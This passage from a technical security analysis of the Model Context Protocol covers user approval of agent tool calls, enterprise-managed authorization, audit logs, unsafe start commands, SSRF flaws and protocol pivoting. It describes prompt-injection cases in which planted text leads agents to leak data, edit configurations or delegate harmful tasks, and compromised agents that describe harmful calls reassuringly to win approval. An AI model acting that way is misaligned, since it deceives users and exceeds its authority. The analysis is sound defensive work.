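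These rules are less binding than their wording suggests. The specification gives "must" its formal meaning only in capitals, and the overview that lists the principles uses lower case. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) does use capitals, but to recommend that hosts ask users to confirm sensitive operations and show them a tool's inputs before calling the server, so that users can spot a leak. The maintainers also concede in the overview that the protocol cannot enforce its principles. A server receives the same message whether the user read the request, clicked without reading it or never saw it.

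### When an approval carries weight

An approval is good evidence of what a user wants only if she understands it, it names a specific action, it still describes what will happen, and she could practically have refused. None of the three acts reliably meets all four conditions.

| Condition | Connecting a server | Granting account access | Approving a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| She understands it | Rarely, because the model reads far more about the tools than she does | Partly, because the page lists permissions but not how the agent will use them | Only if the host displays the effect clearly |
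| It names a specific action | No | No, only kinds of action | Yes |
| It still describes what will happen | Not if the server changes | Yes for the permissions, no for their use | Yes, if the host sends exactly what it showed |
| She can practically refuse | Yes, if she can do without the server | Yes, though often only the whole request | Yes for one call, but hardly for hundreds |

A tool call can change after the user has seen it, but ordinary code can deal with this weakness in user approval. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, recommend tying each approval to the exact tool, file and recipient, and checking again if any of them changes. No such fix exists for a user who does not understand the request or has stopped reading requests.

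### How people respond to approval requests

The largest body of data comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Its users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure proves little by itself, because most of the commands are probably harmless and deserve approval.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding task, without telling them which behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which suggests that repetition reduces attention.

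The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so people may be more careful in real work. Anthropic also published the results to justify replacing most of these prompts with an automatic check. But real users show signs of fatigue too. In the same data, 62% had either used a mode that skips permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

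Users are much more willing to reject plans than commands, and they turn down 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. Many of those rejections may have nothing to do with safety, since a user may just want a different design. Still, users can judge a plan because it describes what they will get, whereas they may not be able to work out the effects of a command.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt did not show what would happen to the files. For example, a short command to run a script looks routine, but a user who approves it also approves everything inside the script. The reports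 cover only cases that went wrong, so they do not show how often approval fails.

Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better consent prompt would help. In one of their scenarios, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. An instruction hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice data into a report, and the agent later asks the user for permission to send that report to the auditor. The recipient is approved, the tool is permitted and the file has an ordinary name. The request is specific and accurate, and the user could easily refuse it, but she cannot understand what she would be approving without knowing how the agent made the file.

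Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged six harmful and six harmless requests, using one of four designs:

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The inputs, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
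| The same facts, organised around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information helped but took more time. It is less certain whether organising the facts also helped. After adjustment, the last design reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When the harm depended on a link across several steps, people using either design approved 7 of 30 harmful requests.

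The volunteers did much better than Anthropic's testers, even with the plainest prompt, probably because half the requests they reviewed were harmful and they made only 12 decisions, so they had reason to stay alert. Harmful requests are rare in ordinary use, so users probably approve a larger share of them than the table shows.

A consent prompt is also only as reliable as the source of its information. *Are You Sure? (2026)* examines how agents compromised by an attacker can exploit the user's biases. Such an agent could describe a harmful call in reassuring words, so Hossain and colleagues build their prompts from a separate record of the agent's calls instead of the agent's own account. When they let the software that produces this record block calls by itself, harmful effects fell from 43.3% to 5.0% of cases for one agent. They designed both the software and the test cases, so other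 attackers might succeed more often.

Anthropic drew a similar conclusion and made an automatic check the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans in August 2026. The check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers had seen. However, it relies on a model's estimate of what the user would allow, which is not the same as the user's consent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

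All these studies concern approval of an agent's individual actions. They do not measure how well people judge a new server or a consent page. People make fewer of these decisions but understand less about their consequences.

### How an organisation can decide instead

A company can take the decisions about servers and accounts away from individual employees. Parecki, who works for the identity company Okta, proposed a way to do this in MCP in *Enable enterprise IdP policy controls during MCP OAuth flows* (June 2025). The result, Enterprise-Managed Authorization, became a stable extension in June 2026. It uses the company's identity provider, the service that lets employees log in once for all their work programs. It follows a general pattern called Cross App Access, which also works outside MCP.

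Suppose a company wants its employees' chat program to use a project-tracking server run by an outside supplier. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* and Model Context Protocol's *Identity assertion*, a guide to the official Python library, describe the process:

1. An administrator sets rules at the identity provider for which employees may use the server, and with which scopes.
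2. An employee logs in to the chat program through the identity provider, and the client receives a signed statement of who she is.
3. The client sends this statement back to the identity provider and asks for access to the project-tracking server.
4. The identity provider checks the administrator's rules. If they do not allow the access, the process ends here.
5. If they do, the identity provider signs a short-lived grant. It names the employee, the client, the server and the authorisation server that may accept it.
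6. The client proves its own identity to that authorisation server and presents the grant. The authorisation server checks the signature and expiry time, confirms that the grant names this client and a server it is responsible for, and makes sure that nobody has used the grant before.
7. The authorisation server issues an access token, and the client calls the project-tracking server as usual.

The employee never sees a consent page for the project-tracking server. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) still allows the supplier's authorisation server to refuse a grant or allow fewer scopes, so the supplier keeps some control. The project-tracking server needs no changes, because it receives an ordinary access token.

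As of the June Model Context Protocol announcement, Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension. Claude and Visual Studio Code supported it as hosts, and Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase supported it in their servers.

### What central control restores

Closed enterprise software relied on known parties and reviewed connections, and the extension largely restores both. One specialist can examine a server for thousands of employees who would otherwise each judge it alone. An employee cannot accidentally connect a personal account to a work tool. The Python library refuses these grants to clients that register dynamically, so a stranger's client cannot register itself and then reuse an employee's earlier consent, as in the attack on proxies.

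For this kind of grant, the same library goes further than the extension requires and accepts only an authorisation server configured in advance, rather than getting one from the MCP server. A compromised MCP server therefore cannot direct the client to send the client's secret and the employee's grant to an attacker.

Central control also makes it easier to withdraw access when someone leaves. The identity provider can refuse the next grant at once, but a token that the client already holds may work until it expires, so access may not end immediately, as the official guide claims it does. Tokens last five minutes in the Python library's example and 24 hours in one of Parecki and colleagues' examples. The library's example issues no refresh token, so the client has to return to the identity provider each time its access token expires.

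The Agentic AI Foundation argues that asking each user for consent is "the wrong model" for companies. The argument is persuasive for connecting servers and granting access to accounts, because an administrator can understand what is being approved better than most employees can. But an administrator's approval is no more specific than an employee's. It covers a server and a set of scopes, perhaps for months, and becomes outdated if the server's tools change. The model still reads the server's descriptions and chooses the calls, so approval of individual calls remains as important and as unreliable as before.

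Automatic connection may increase the risk from unreviewed flows between servers. According to the MCP announcement, servers will connect the first time an employee logs in, with no further setup. An employee who would have connected two servers may then have ten, with many more flows between them. A host can avoid this by loading only the servers that a task needs.

### Individuals and outside organisations

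People who use an agent at home usually have no administrator to decide for them. The official guide calls user-driven consent "ideal" for consumers because it gives them control over their data. It does give them control, but the measurements of approval behaviour make "ideal" hard to defend. Parecki and colleagues also describe a version for consumer services, in which customers log in to one platform that vouches for them to other companies. Customers then see fewer consent pages because the platform's operator decides for them.

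The extension also works only where trust already exists. The supplier's authorisation server must accept the company's identity provider for logins, and both must recognise the client. An open protocol also lets a user connect to servers whose makers have no relationship with her employer, and the extension cannot be used for those connections. Parecki and colleagues allow some flexibility about the client, so an email program might use a grant at a calendar company where it has never registered, if that company chooses to accept such clients.

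Trust also does not pass along a chain of organisations. If the project-tracking server needs data from another company, it cannot reuse the employee's grant there. It needs a new grant from an identity provider that the other company trusts, or some other form of authorisation. Parecki and colleagues also recommend the method only for clients that can keep a credential secret. Other clients should send the user to an ordinary consent page.

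### Whose name is on the request

Whether a user or an organisation gave permission, an investigator may later need to find out who used it. If a project disappears from a project-tracking server, for example, how much the investigator can learn from the server's log depends on how the agent identified itself.

| | Agent acts as the user | Agent acts on the user's behalf | Agent acts under its own name |
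|---|---|---|---|
| User in the log | The employee | The employee | None |
| Program in the log | None | The chat program | The clean-up agent |
| Action in the log | Delete project 31 | Delete project 31 | Delete project 31 |
| What an investigator learns | Whose account made the request | Whose authority the request used, and through which program | Which agent made the request |
| What remains unknown | Whether the employee or an agent acted | Which agent inside the program acted | Who, if anyone, asked for it |

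An agent that uses an employee's password or browser session acts as her, and the log may attribute actions to her that she never saw. An agent with its own account avoids this and suits work that nobody requests directly, such as a nightly clean-up. But if employees can give that agent instructions, it may use its broad access to do things they have no permission to do. When a particular person makes the request, it is usually better for the agent to act on her behalf, because her permissions still limit what it can do and the log records both her and the agent.

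Enterprise-Managed Authorization produces this kind of record. The grant names the employee and the client, and the Python library passes the employee's identity to the tool, but the record may not identify the agent. If the chat program runs five agents, all five may appear in the log as the chat program. Parecki and colleagues warn that a client's identity is "not a substitute for actor identity". A client can include a separate credential for the agent in its request to the identity provider, but their draft does not define how to check it. Without a defined check, a client could combine an employee's genuine login with the credential of an unrelated, less trusted agent and obtain more authority than that agent should have.

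The log also does not record why the agent deleted the project. The employee may have asked for it, the model may have misunderstood her, or it may have followed instructions in text written by a stranger. To find out, the investigator needs the host's record of her request and of the text the model read, and needs to know what any approval prompt showed her. The single audit trail at the identity provider, which the MCP announcement advertises, covers decisions about access. It has no record of the deletion because the client sends its tool calls directly to the server.

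### Work at standards bodies

Companies are already adopting the extension, and the OpenID Foundation has included it in its interoperability tests, but the standard it relies on is unfinished. Parecki and colleagues' text is an IETF working draft. The version of 21 May 2026 was due to expire on 22 November unless a newer one replaced it, and its details could still change. The more general method it builds on, identity chaining, is further along. The IETF (2026) invited final comments on that method by 11 May, before deciding whether to make it a Proposed Standard.

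NIST is at an earlier stage. Its draft paper of February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, consists mainly of questions, such as whether an agent should have a fixed identity or a new one for each task, and how to issue and revoke its keys. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference listing that also mentions a planned demonstration project. NIST has since published a summary of the comments and now accepts feedback on a rolling basis.

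## Default settings for access, local programs and network requests

Default settings apply when nobody makes a decision, unlike consent and company policy, which both depend on someone making one. If a developer puts a calendar server online without thinking about logins, the library's default settings determine whether strangers can call it.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave the classic advice that a system should deny access unless someone has granted it, because mistakes then come to light. If a system lists what people may do, a missing entry blocks a legitimate user, who complains, whereas a missing entry in a list of what people may not do lets an intruder in, possibly without anyone noticing.

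The same reasoning applies to agents. If an agent starts without permission to delete calendar events, its user finds out the first time they want one deleted, whereas starting with that permission causes no visible problem until the agent deletes the wrong event.

### Why defaults matter more in an open protocol

An administrator usually reviews the settings of closed enterprise software before anyone at the company uses it, but nobody does this for the nearly 50,000 records in the official MCP registry. A developer who copies an example into a new server also copies its settings, so a careless default in a popular library can spread to many servers whose developers never considered it.

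Defaults that were harmless at first can also stay in place after a server's use changes. The NSA gives the example of a simple weather server that a developer deploys without restrictions. Someone later reuses it to handle sensitive information about the people or property at a location, without adding any restrictions.

Akamai and Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, both say that the July 2026 revision of MCP moved enforcement from the protocol to developers. For example, developers are now responsible for checking who may open a shopping basket, and there is no check unless they add one.

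Langflow, a program for building agents, logged users in automatically by default. According to *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026), IBM disclosed in October 2026 that anyone who contacted Langflow's automatic login address received full administrator access. Earlier fixes had shortened the life of Langflow's access tokens but left the unsafe default in place, so anyone could still get one. By contrast, the hosting platform Smithery requires a token on every server.

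### The dispute over start commands

A host has to start a local server before using it, so the host's configuration contains a start command for each one. The official MCP libraries run whatever command it contains. Claw Times reports that OX Security called this a "critical, systemic" vulnerability on 15 April 2026.

OX Security argues that developers inherit the danger from the libraries. Tom's Hardware reports that the official Python, TypeScript, Java and Rust libraries all behave the same way, which suggests a design decision rather than one programmer's mistake. An attacker who can change the configuration can run any command with the product's privileges. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, OX Security thought attackers could then reach data including user data, databases, API keys and chat histories.

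The attacker first needs some influence over the configuration, and CSO Online's *RCE by design* describes two ways to get it. Some hosted products let users configure MCP servers without restricting the start commands, which run on the hosting company's machines. In a code editor, a hostile web page could lead the agent to edit the configuration file. Most editors ask the user before changing that file, but Windsurf changed it without asking by default, so the attack worked without a click from the user.

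Anthropic declined to change the protocol and told the researchers that the behaviour was "expected". A reasonable argument for this position is that a local server is a program, and someone who configures one wants the host to run it. The library also cannot determine whether the person who entered the command owns the machine or is a customer of a hosted service, but the product's developer can.

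Under the official Model Context Protocol guidance, a client that offers one-click installation of local servers must show the user the complete command, identify it as potentially dangerous and get explicit approval before running it.

The numbers in the press coverage make the exposure look better established than it is:

| OX Security's figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than 150 million | Downloads of affected software |
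| Up to 200,000 | Estimated number of vulnerable servers |
| More than 7,000 | Servers that anyone can reach over the internet |
| More than 200 | Open-source projects |
| 6 | Live products on which OX Security ran commands |

Only the last figure comes from attacks on working products. The estimate of 200,000 is almost 30 times the number of publicly accessible servers, but the bdtechtalks article *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* describes all 200,000 as public and potentially exposed. A publicly accessible server is not necessarily vulnerable, because the attack requires control over a start command. Download counts are an even weaker measure of how many servers are vulnerable.

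The six successful tests are still serious because those products had paying customers. bdtechtalks also reports more than ten vulnerability identifiers and says the researchers got past the security checks of 9 of 11 major MCP marketplaces. Marketplace review was therefore a poor substitute for a safe default.

According to practiceoverflow's *When "Expected Behavior" Means RCE*, the MCP working group later chose extensions over changes to the core protocol. Under the guidance for revision 2026-07-28, the client still runs the command that starts the server. The guidance warns that the server gets the same privileges as the client, and it recommends but does not require a sandbox.

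### When a repeated mistake becomes the protocol's responsibility

The argument for holding MCP's maintainers responsible has five premises:

1. The official libraries run any start command in the configuration.
2. In some products, people who should not control the machine can change the configuration.
3. Many separate teams have failed to restrict the commands those people can run.
4. When many separate teams make the same mistake, the design of the library they share is part of the cause.
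5. The maintainers can prevent the mistake at a reasonable cost to legitimate users.

If all five are true, the maintainers should change the libraries' default behaviour, because one change there would protect products whose developers never think about the problem.

In its answer, Anthropic accepts that the libraries work this way. CSO Online supports the next two premises by naming nine products, including Langflow and LiteLLM, that did not filter start commands. But the list does not show how many teams did filter them, and most code editors at least asked the user before changing the configuration.

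One objection to the fourth premise is that every major programming language can run commands, and few people blame the language when developers let strangers choose which commands to run. However, a developer who calls a language's function for running commands knows what it does, whereas one who uses a library to "connect to a server" may not realise that connecting can mean running a program. The library's design makes that misunderstanding more likely.

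Most of the disagreement is about the fifth premise. A library cannot reliably recognise a malicious start command, because an MCP server can be almost any program. But it could refuse to start anything until the developer supplied a list of permitted commands or deliberately turned the restriction off. A developer who forgot to do either would have a server that did not start, the kind of failure Saltzer and Schroeder preferred, instead of a product that ran strangers' commands.

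The change would break existing products until their developers updated them, and makers of desktop programs would often turn the restriction off because their users legitimately choose their own servers. These drawbacks seem acceptable for a major new version of a library, although nobody appears to have measured them.

The start command is a setting on the host's own machine. It is not sent in MCP messages, so changing the message format would not make it safer. Calling this a flaw in the protocol itself, as bdtechtalks does, is therefore less accurate. Anthropic is right that running a configured command is not a bug, but the libraries could still have a safer default, as OX Security says. The product's developer remains responsible for who can edit the configuration, since a library has no way to check this.

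A flaw in MCP Inspector, a program for testing servers under development, went beyond what anyone could reasonably call expected behaviour. The program accepted messages without verifying them, so attackers could make it run commands that its user had never configured. The NSA reports that version 0.14.1 fixed the flaw.

### Servers that fetch any address

A second dispute concerns the default for outgoing network requests. Suppose a company has an MCP server that fetches web pages for its agents. Text written by a stranger leads an agent to request an address inside the company's network, such as a private administration page. The firewall would block the stranger from reaching that page directly, but the server is already behind it. Engineers call this server-side request forgery (SSRF). It can also expose the credentials that many cloud services provide to their own machines at an internal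 address.

The independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin reported this type of flaw to five organisations, all of which fixed it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, describes the cases:

- **Google.** Its MCP Toolbox for Databases did not check the network address a request would reach or restrict redirects, which send a request on to a second address. A manipulated input could therefore direct a request to an internal system. Google added lists of allowed and blocked addresses and credited Mohiuddin. The flaw had a severity rating of 8.0 out of 10.
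- **JPMorgan Chase.** A server for searching documentation had two tools that fetched pages. One accepted only approved domains, while the other fetched any address. JPMorgan had adapted the server from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller.
- **Weaviate.** The database company restricted the address settings of its Google module to Google's own services.
- **DINUM.** The French government's digital directorate ran a server for the national open-data platform, which fetched addresses that data providers had supplied.
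- **Tangerang.** The Indonesian city's government fixed the same type of flaw in its server.

A public security advisory confirms the Google case. Details of the other cases come largely from Mohiuddin's account. He also says that five US federal MCP servers, including one for veterans' claims, have unresolved findings.

### Is the cause structural?

In May 2026 Mohiuddin argued that the problem was structural. If so, he predicted, teams that shared no code or owner would all produce it. In October he wrote that his argument "stopped being a guess" with the five fixes.

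The prediction came true, but it does not distinguish well between the two explanations. Developers made this mistake in web software long before MCP, so five unrelated teams could have made it even if MCP contributed nothing. Mohiuddin was also looking for the flaw, and the five cases he found mean little without the number of servers he examined. A better test would compare MCP servers that fetch addresses with similar web services that do not use MCP.

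CloudSEK cites an estimate from the security company BlueRock, which found that 36.7% of more than 7,000 MCP servers were vulnerable to the flaw. That is a large share, especially since many servers have no reason to fetch addresses. But the estimate has no comparison group outside MCP. Automated counts of this kind also need manual confirmation, since Kraishan's check of scanner warnings about command injection found that most were wrong.

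In *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, a June draft for the IETF, Syed (2026) explains that the host trusts the server to limit what its tools can do, while the server trusts the host to send checked inputs. Each leaves the check to the other. An open protocol could plausibly make this old mistake more common, because the makers of the host and the server may never have discussed who should check an address.

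The official guidance's section on SSRF gives detailed advice for clients that look up authorisation servers, and for authorisation servers that fetch clients' metadata documents. It does not address MCP tools whose purpose is to fetch whatever address an agent supplies. A developer of such a tool could follow the section closely and still not realise that the tool needs the same protection.

The draft overstates the point when it says MCP has no binding security requirements, because servers that support authorisation must follow MCP's rules on token audiences and PKCE. One of the draft's proposed rules also became outdated in July, because it requires servers to wait for an opening exchange that MCP has since removed.

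The opposing view is that these are ordinary coding errors. Akamai found flaws in MCP servers for two Apache databases, Doris and Pinot, and for Alibaba's database service. It describes them as common types: unchecked input in database queries, missing authentication and data open to anyone. The Coalition for Secure AI likewise classes unrestricted network access as a conventional threat. The JPMorgan case also supports this view, because one tool on the server had a check and another did not, and MCP did not prevent JPMorgan's developers from adding the missing one.

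Both explanations can be partly right. The error predates MCP, but MCP adds a caller that strangers can influence and makes it unclear who is responsible for what. The available evidence shows that capable teams make this error, but not that MCP makes it more common.

### Why checking the address is difficult

The server can guard against this by rejecting internal addresses, but a single check before connecting can miss them. A website's name may lead to a public address when the server checks it and to an internal one when the server connects, a trick called DNS rebinding. An acceptable address may also redirect the request to an internal one. Syed therefore recommends that the server check the actual network address when it connects, refuse redirects by default, and repeat the check for each destination if it does follow them.

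The official guidance advises developers not to write such checks themselves, because attackers can write the same address in forms that homemade code misses. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-141591* (2026) supports this warning. It describes a flaw in the address validation functions of mcp-fetch-server, a public server for fetching web pages. The flaw received a severity rating of 9.2, and version 1.2.0 fixed it. OffSeq knew of no attacks that had used it.

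If a list of forbidden addresses misses one, everything still appears to work, a weakness that Saltzer and Schroeder described. A list of permitted destinations is safer and suits a server like Weaviate's, which only needs to contact Google, but not a tool meant to read any public website. For such a tool, the company can block internal destinations at the network, so that the block holds even if the server's check fails. Syed recommends doing this in the operating system or container, in addition to the check in the server.

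### Protocol pivoting

Mohiuddin's draft also describes attacks that move between protocols. *Protocol Pivoting* (2026), a preprint from May, defines protocol pivoting as a multi-step attack that enters through one protocol and gains abilities available only through another. It attributes such attacks to designing each protocol on the assumption that it operates alone.

Suppose a company's purchasing agent uses MCP for its tools and A2A to delegate work. Syed's sequence would then run as follows:

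1. A stranger places an instruction in a document that the agent reads.
2. The agent follows the instruction and uses an MCP tool to contact an internal system.
3. It delegates a task to a second agent through A2A, and the second agent trusts the request because it comes from a colleague.
4. The second agent negotiates with an outside supplier in the first agent's name.

A team that reviews only the MCP connection would miss the last two steps, and one that reviews only A2A would see a normal request from a known agent.

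Each of these steps was already familiar. In March, Schneider (2026) had explained in *AI agents as attack pivots* how agents let attackers move between isolated systems through prompt injection and delegated authority, without stolen credentials or new network connections. *Cross-protocol Attack Surface Analysis in Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026), also from March, examined the boundary where a system translates between protocols. Protocol pivoting can therefore fairly be called prompt injection under a new name, though the name draws attention to a place where information is lost. Eon's engineers found that A2A does not carry the identity of the person who made a request, so the second agent may be unable to check whether that person could have authorised the negotiation.

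The draft leaves this pattern for further analysis and does not measure how often it would work. The pattern adds little to the argument about SSRF, because an agent can send a harmful address to a server through MCP alone, and a server can have the flaw without a second protocol.

### Comparing the choices

Seven settings determine most of what an agent can do when nobody has given it specific instructions about access. Each has a cautious option that addresses a particular threat but makes some legitimate work harder.

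| Cautious default | Threat it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Require authorisation | Strangers who call a server directly | Login set-up, even for public data |
| Grant read-only access | Deleted or altered records | The user must grant more access before the agent can change anything |
| Offer only chosen tools | Misuse of tools that the task does not need | Someone has to choose, and the agent may lack a useful tool |
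| Run servers in a sandbox | A hostile or faulty server that reads files or runs commands | Some servers need extra permissions to work |
| Filter outgoing connections | SSRF and some data theft | Tools that read the open web need exceptions |
| Separate data by sensitivity | Leaks from private sources to public ones | Tasks that need both kinds of data become harder |
| Log every tool call | Harm that nobody can trace afterwards | Storage, and a new collection of private data to protect |

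The NSA, the Coalition and the MCP project mostly agree on the direction, but they differ in how specific and how demanding they are.

| Setting | NSA | Coalition for Secure AI | Model Context Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Criticises optional access control; advises scanning for open servers | Authenticate clients and apply access rules at every service | Optional, but servers that support it must verify every request |
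| Read or write | Least privilege | Remove write scopes when reading is enough | Basic scopes first, with more on request |
| Tools | Treat automatic discovery with caution unless there are checks on origin or authorisation | One clear purpose per tool; approved servers only | A server may list only the tools that the caller's scopes permit |
| Local privileges | Isolate each tool with the operating system's controls | Always sandbox servers that touch the user's machine | Clients should use a sandbox |
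| Network | A filtering proxy or software that detects data leaks | Restrict network access; sandbox servers that make connections | Consider a filtering proxy for authorisation look-ups |
| Data | Group tools and models by the sensitivity of their data | Keep customers' data apart | Servers should receive only the information they need |
| Logging | Record inputs, identities and, where feasible, hashes of results | Record the tool, its inputs and the prompt behind the call | Basic guidance, according to the NSA |

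**Authorisation.** Servers should require authorisation unless their developers choose to leave them open, since some public servers have nothing to protect. CloudSEK reports that the security company Knostic found 1,862 exposed MCP servers and manually checked 119 of them. All 119 showed their list of tools to anyone who requested it. Strangers may not have been able to call those tools, since a server can publish its list and still require a token for each call.

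Read-only access and a chosen set of tools limit what a misled agent can do, even if no one detects the attack. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends narrow tools, such as one that runs a prepared database query instead of any query the model writes. For example, a support agent given only a tool that looks up one customer's order could not request the whole customer table. The developer has to predict what the agent will need, which is easier for a support agent than for a general assistant.

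Read-only access does not prevent theft, so it works best together with network filtering and limits on combining capabilities.

The NSA names several operating-system tools for building a sandbox, including AppContainers on Windows and AppArmor on Linux. Many developers package MCP servers in containers for convenience, but the Coalition for Secure AI warns that a container alone is not a strong security boundary. It suggests adding isolation, for example with gVisor or Kata Containers.

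The NSA advises companies to explicitly deny access to sensitive files and internal networks that a server does not need, which requires someone to think of everything sensitive. The Model Context Protocol guidance is better. It recommends starting servers with minimal privileges and letting users grant access to particular folders or the network when needed. If a user forgets to grant access to a folder the server needs, the server fails and the user learns of the mistake.

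For one-click installation, however, the same guidance requires clients to ask the user to approve the start command but does not require them to run the server in a sandbox. The strongest requirement should apply to the sandbox, which is the more dependable protection given how often Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command. Few users can judge a server from its start command, and a command that looks harmless can still start a malicious program.

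A sandbox limits only what the server does directly, so it does not protect against a poisoned tool description like the one in the WhatsApp demonstration.

The NSA recommends sending outgoing traffic through a proxy that allows only specific addresses and methods of access. This protects against mistakes in individual servers, since the proxy applies the same rule to all of them. It can also stop a hostile server from sending data to an address its maker controls. The Postmark package would probably have escaped such a filter, because it sent stolen copies of emails through the same service as the genuine messages. A company that lets its agents use GitHub has a similar problem, because agents can publish data in public repositories that anyone can read.

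**Data zones.** The NSA suggests grouping tools and models by the sensitivity of the data they handle. Tools for public information, such as weather, go in one zone, while a company keeps tools for health or financial records separate and controls access to them. This separation works without recognising an attack, unlike a filter for malicious text. But the rule is coarse. For example, an agent in the public zone could not check a patient's appointments before looking up trains.

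For private data, the NSA prefers a server on the organisation's own machines, to reduce the risk of leaks. Such a server also needs a sandbox, because a local server without restrictions may be able to read everything on the employee's laptop, whereas a remote one can receive only the records that the host sends it. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that local servers communicate through stdio where possible, because a hostile web page may be able to reach one that uses HTTP.

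Without logs, a company may never learn which server caused the damage in an attack. The NSA found that many MCP products log nothing or only minimal details. It recommends storing hashes of results, which would limit how much private data the log contains. An investigator can use a hash to confirm that a saved copy of a result is genuine, but cannot recover the result from the hash if no copy exists.

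The Coalition for Secure AI wants the log to include the prompt that led to each call, which would help explain why an agent acted. A gateway can collect calls to many servers in one place, but normally only the host has the full context behind them, so the host is the best place to record it by default.

Strict defaults do little good if people routinely turn them off. Many Claude Code users already skip its permission checks, and they might also disable a sandbox that constantly interrupted their work. Companies can lock some settings, and the Coalition for Secure AI recommends this for confirmation prompts where the risk is unacceptable. For everyone else, host makers have to choose restrictions that most people will accept. A sandbox with access to one project folder and no access to the internal network is a good candidate, because nobody has to judge which server is honest or what the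 user will ask for next. Choosing the right tools or data zones does require that judgement, so a host should begin with few tools and ask before adding more.
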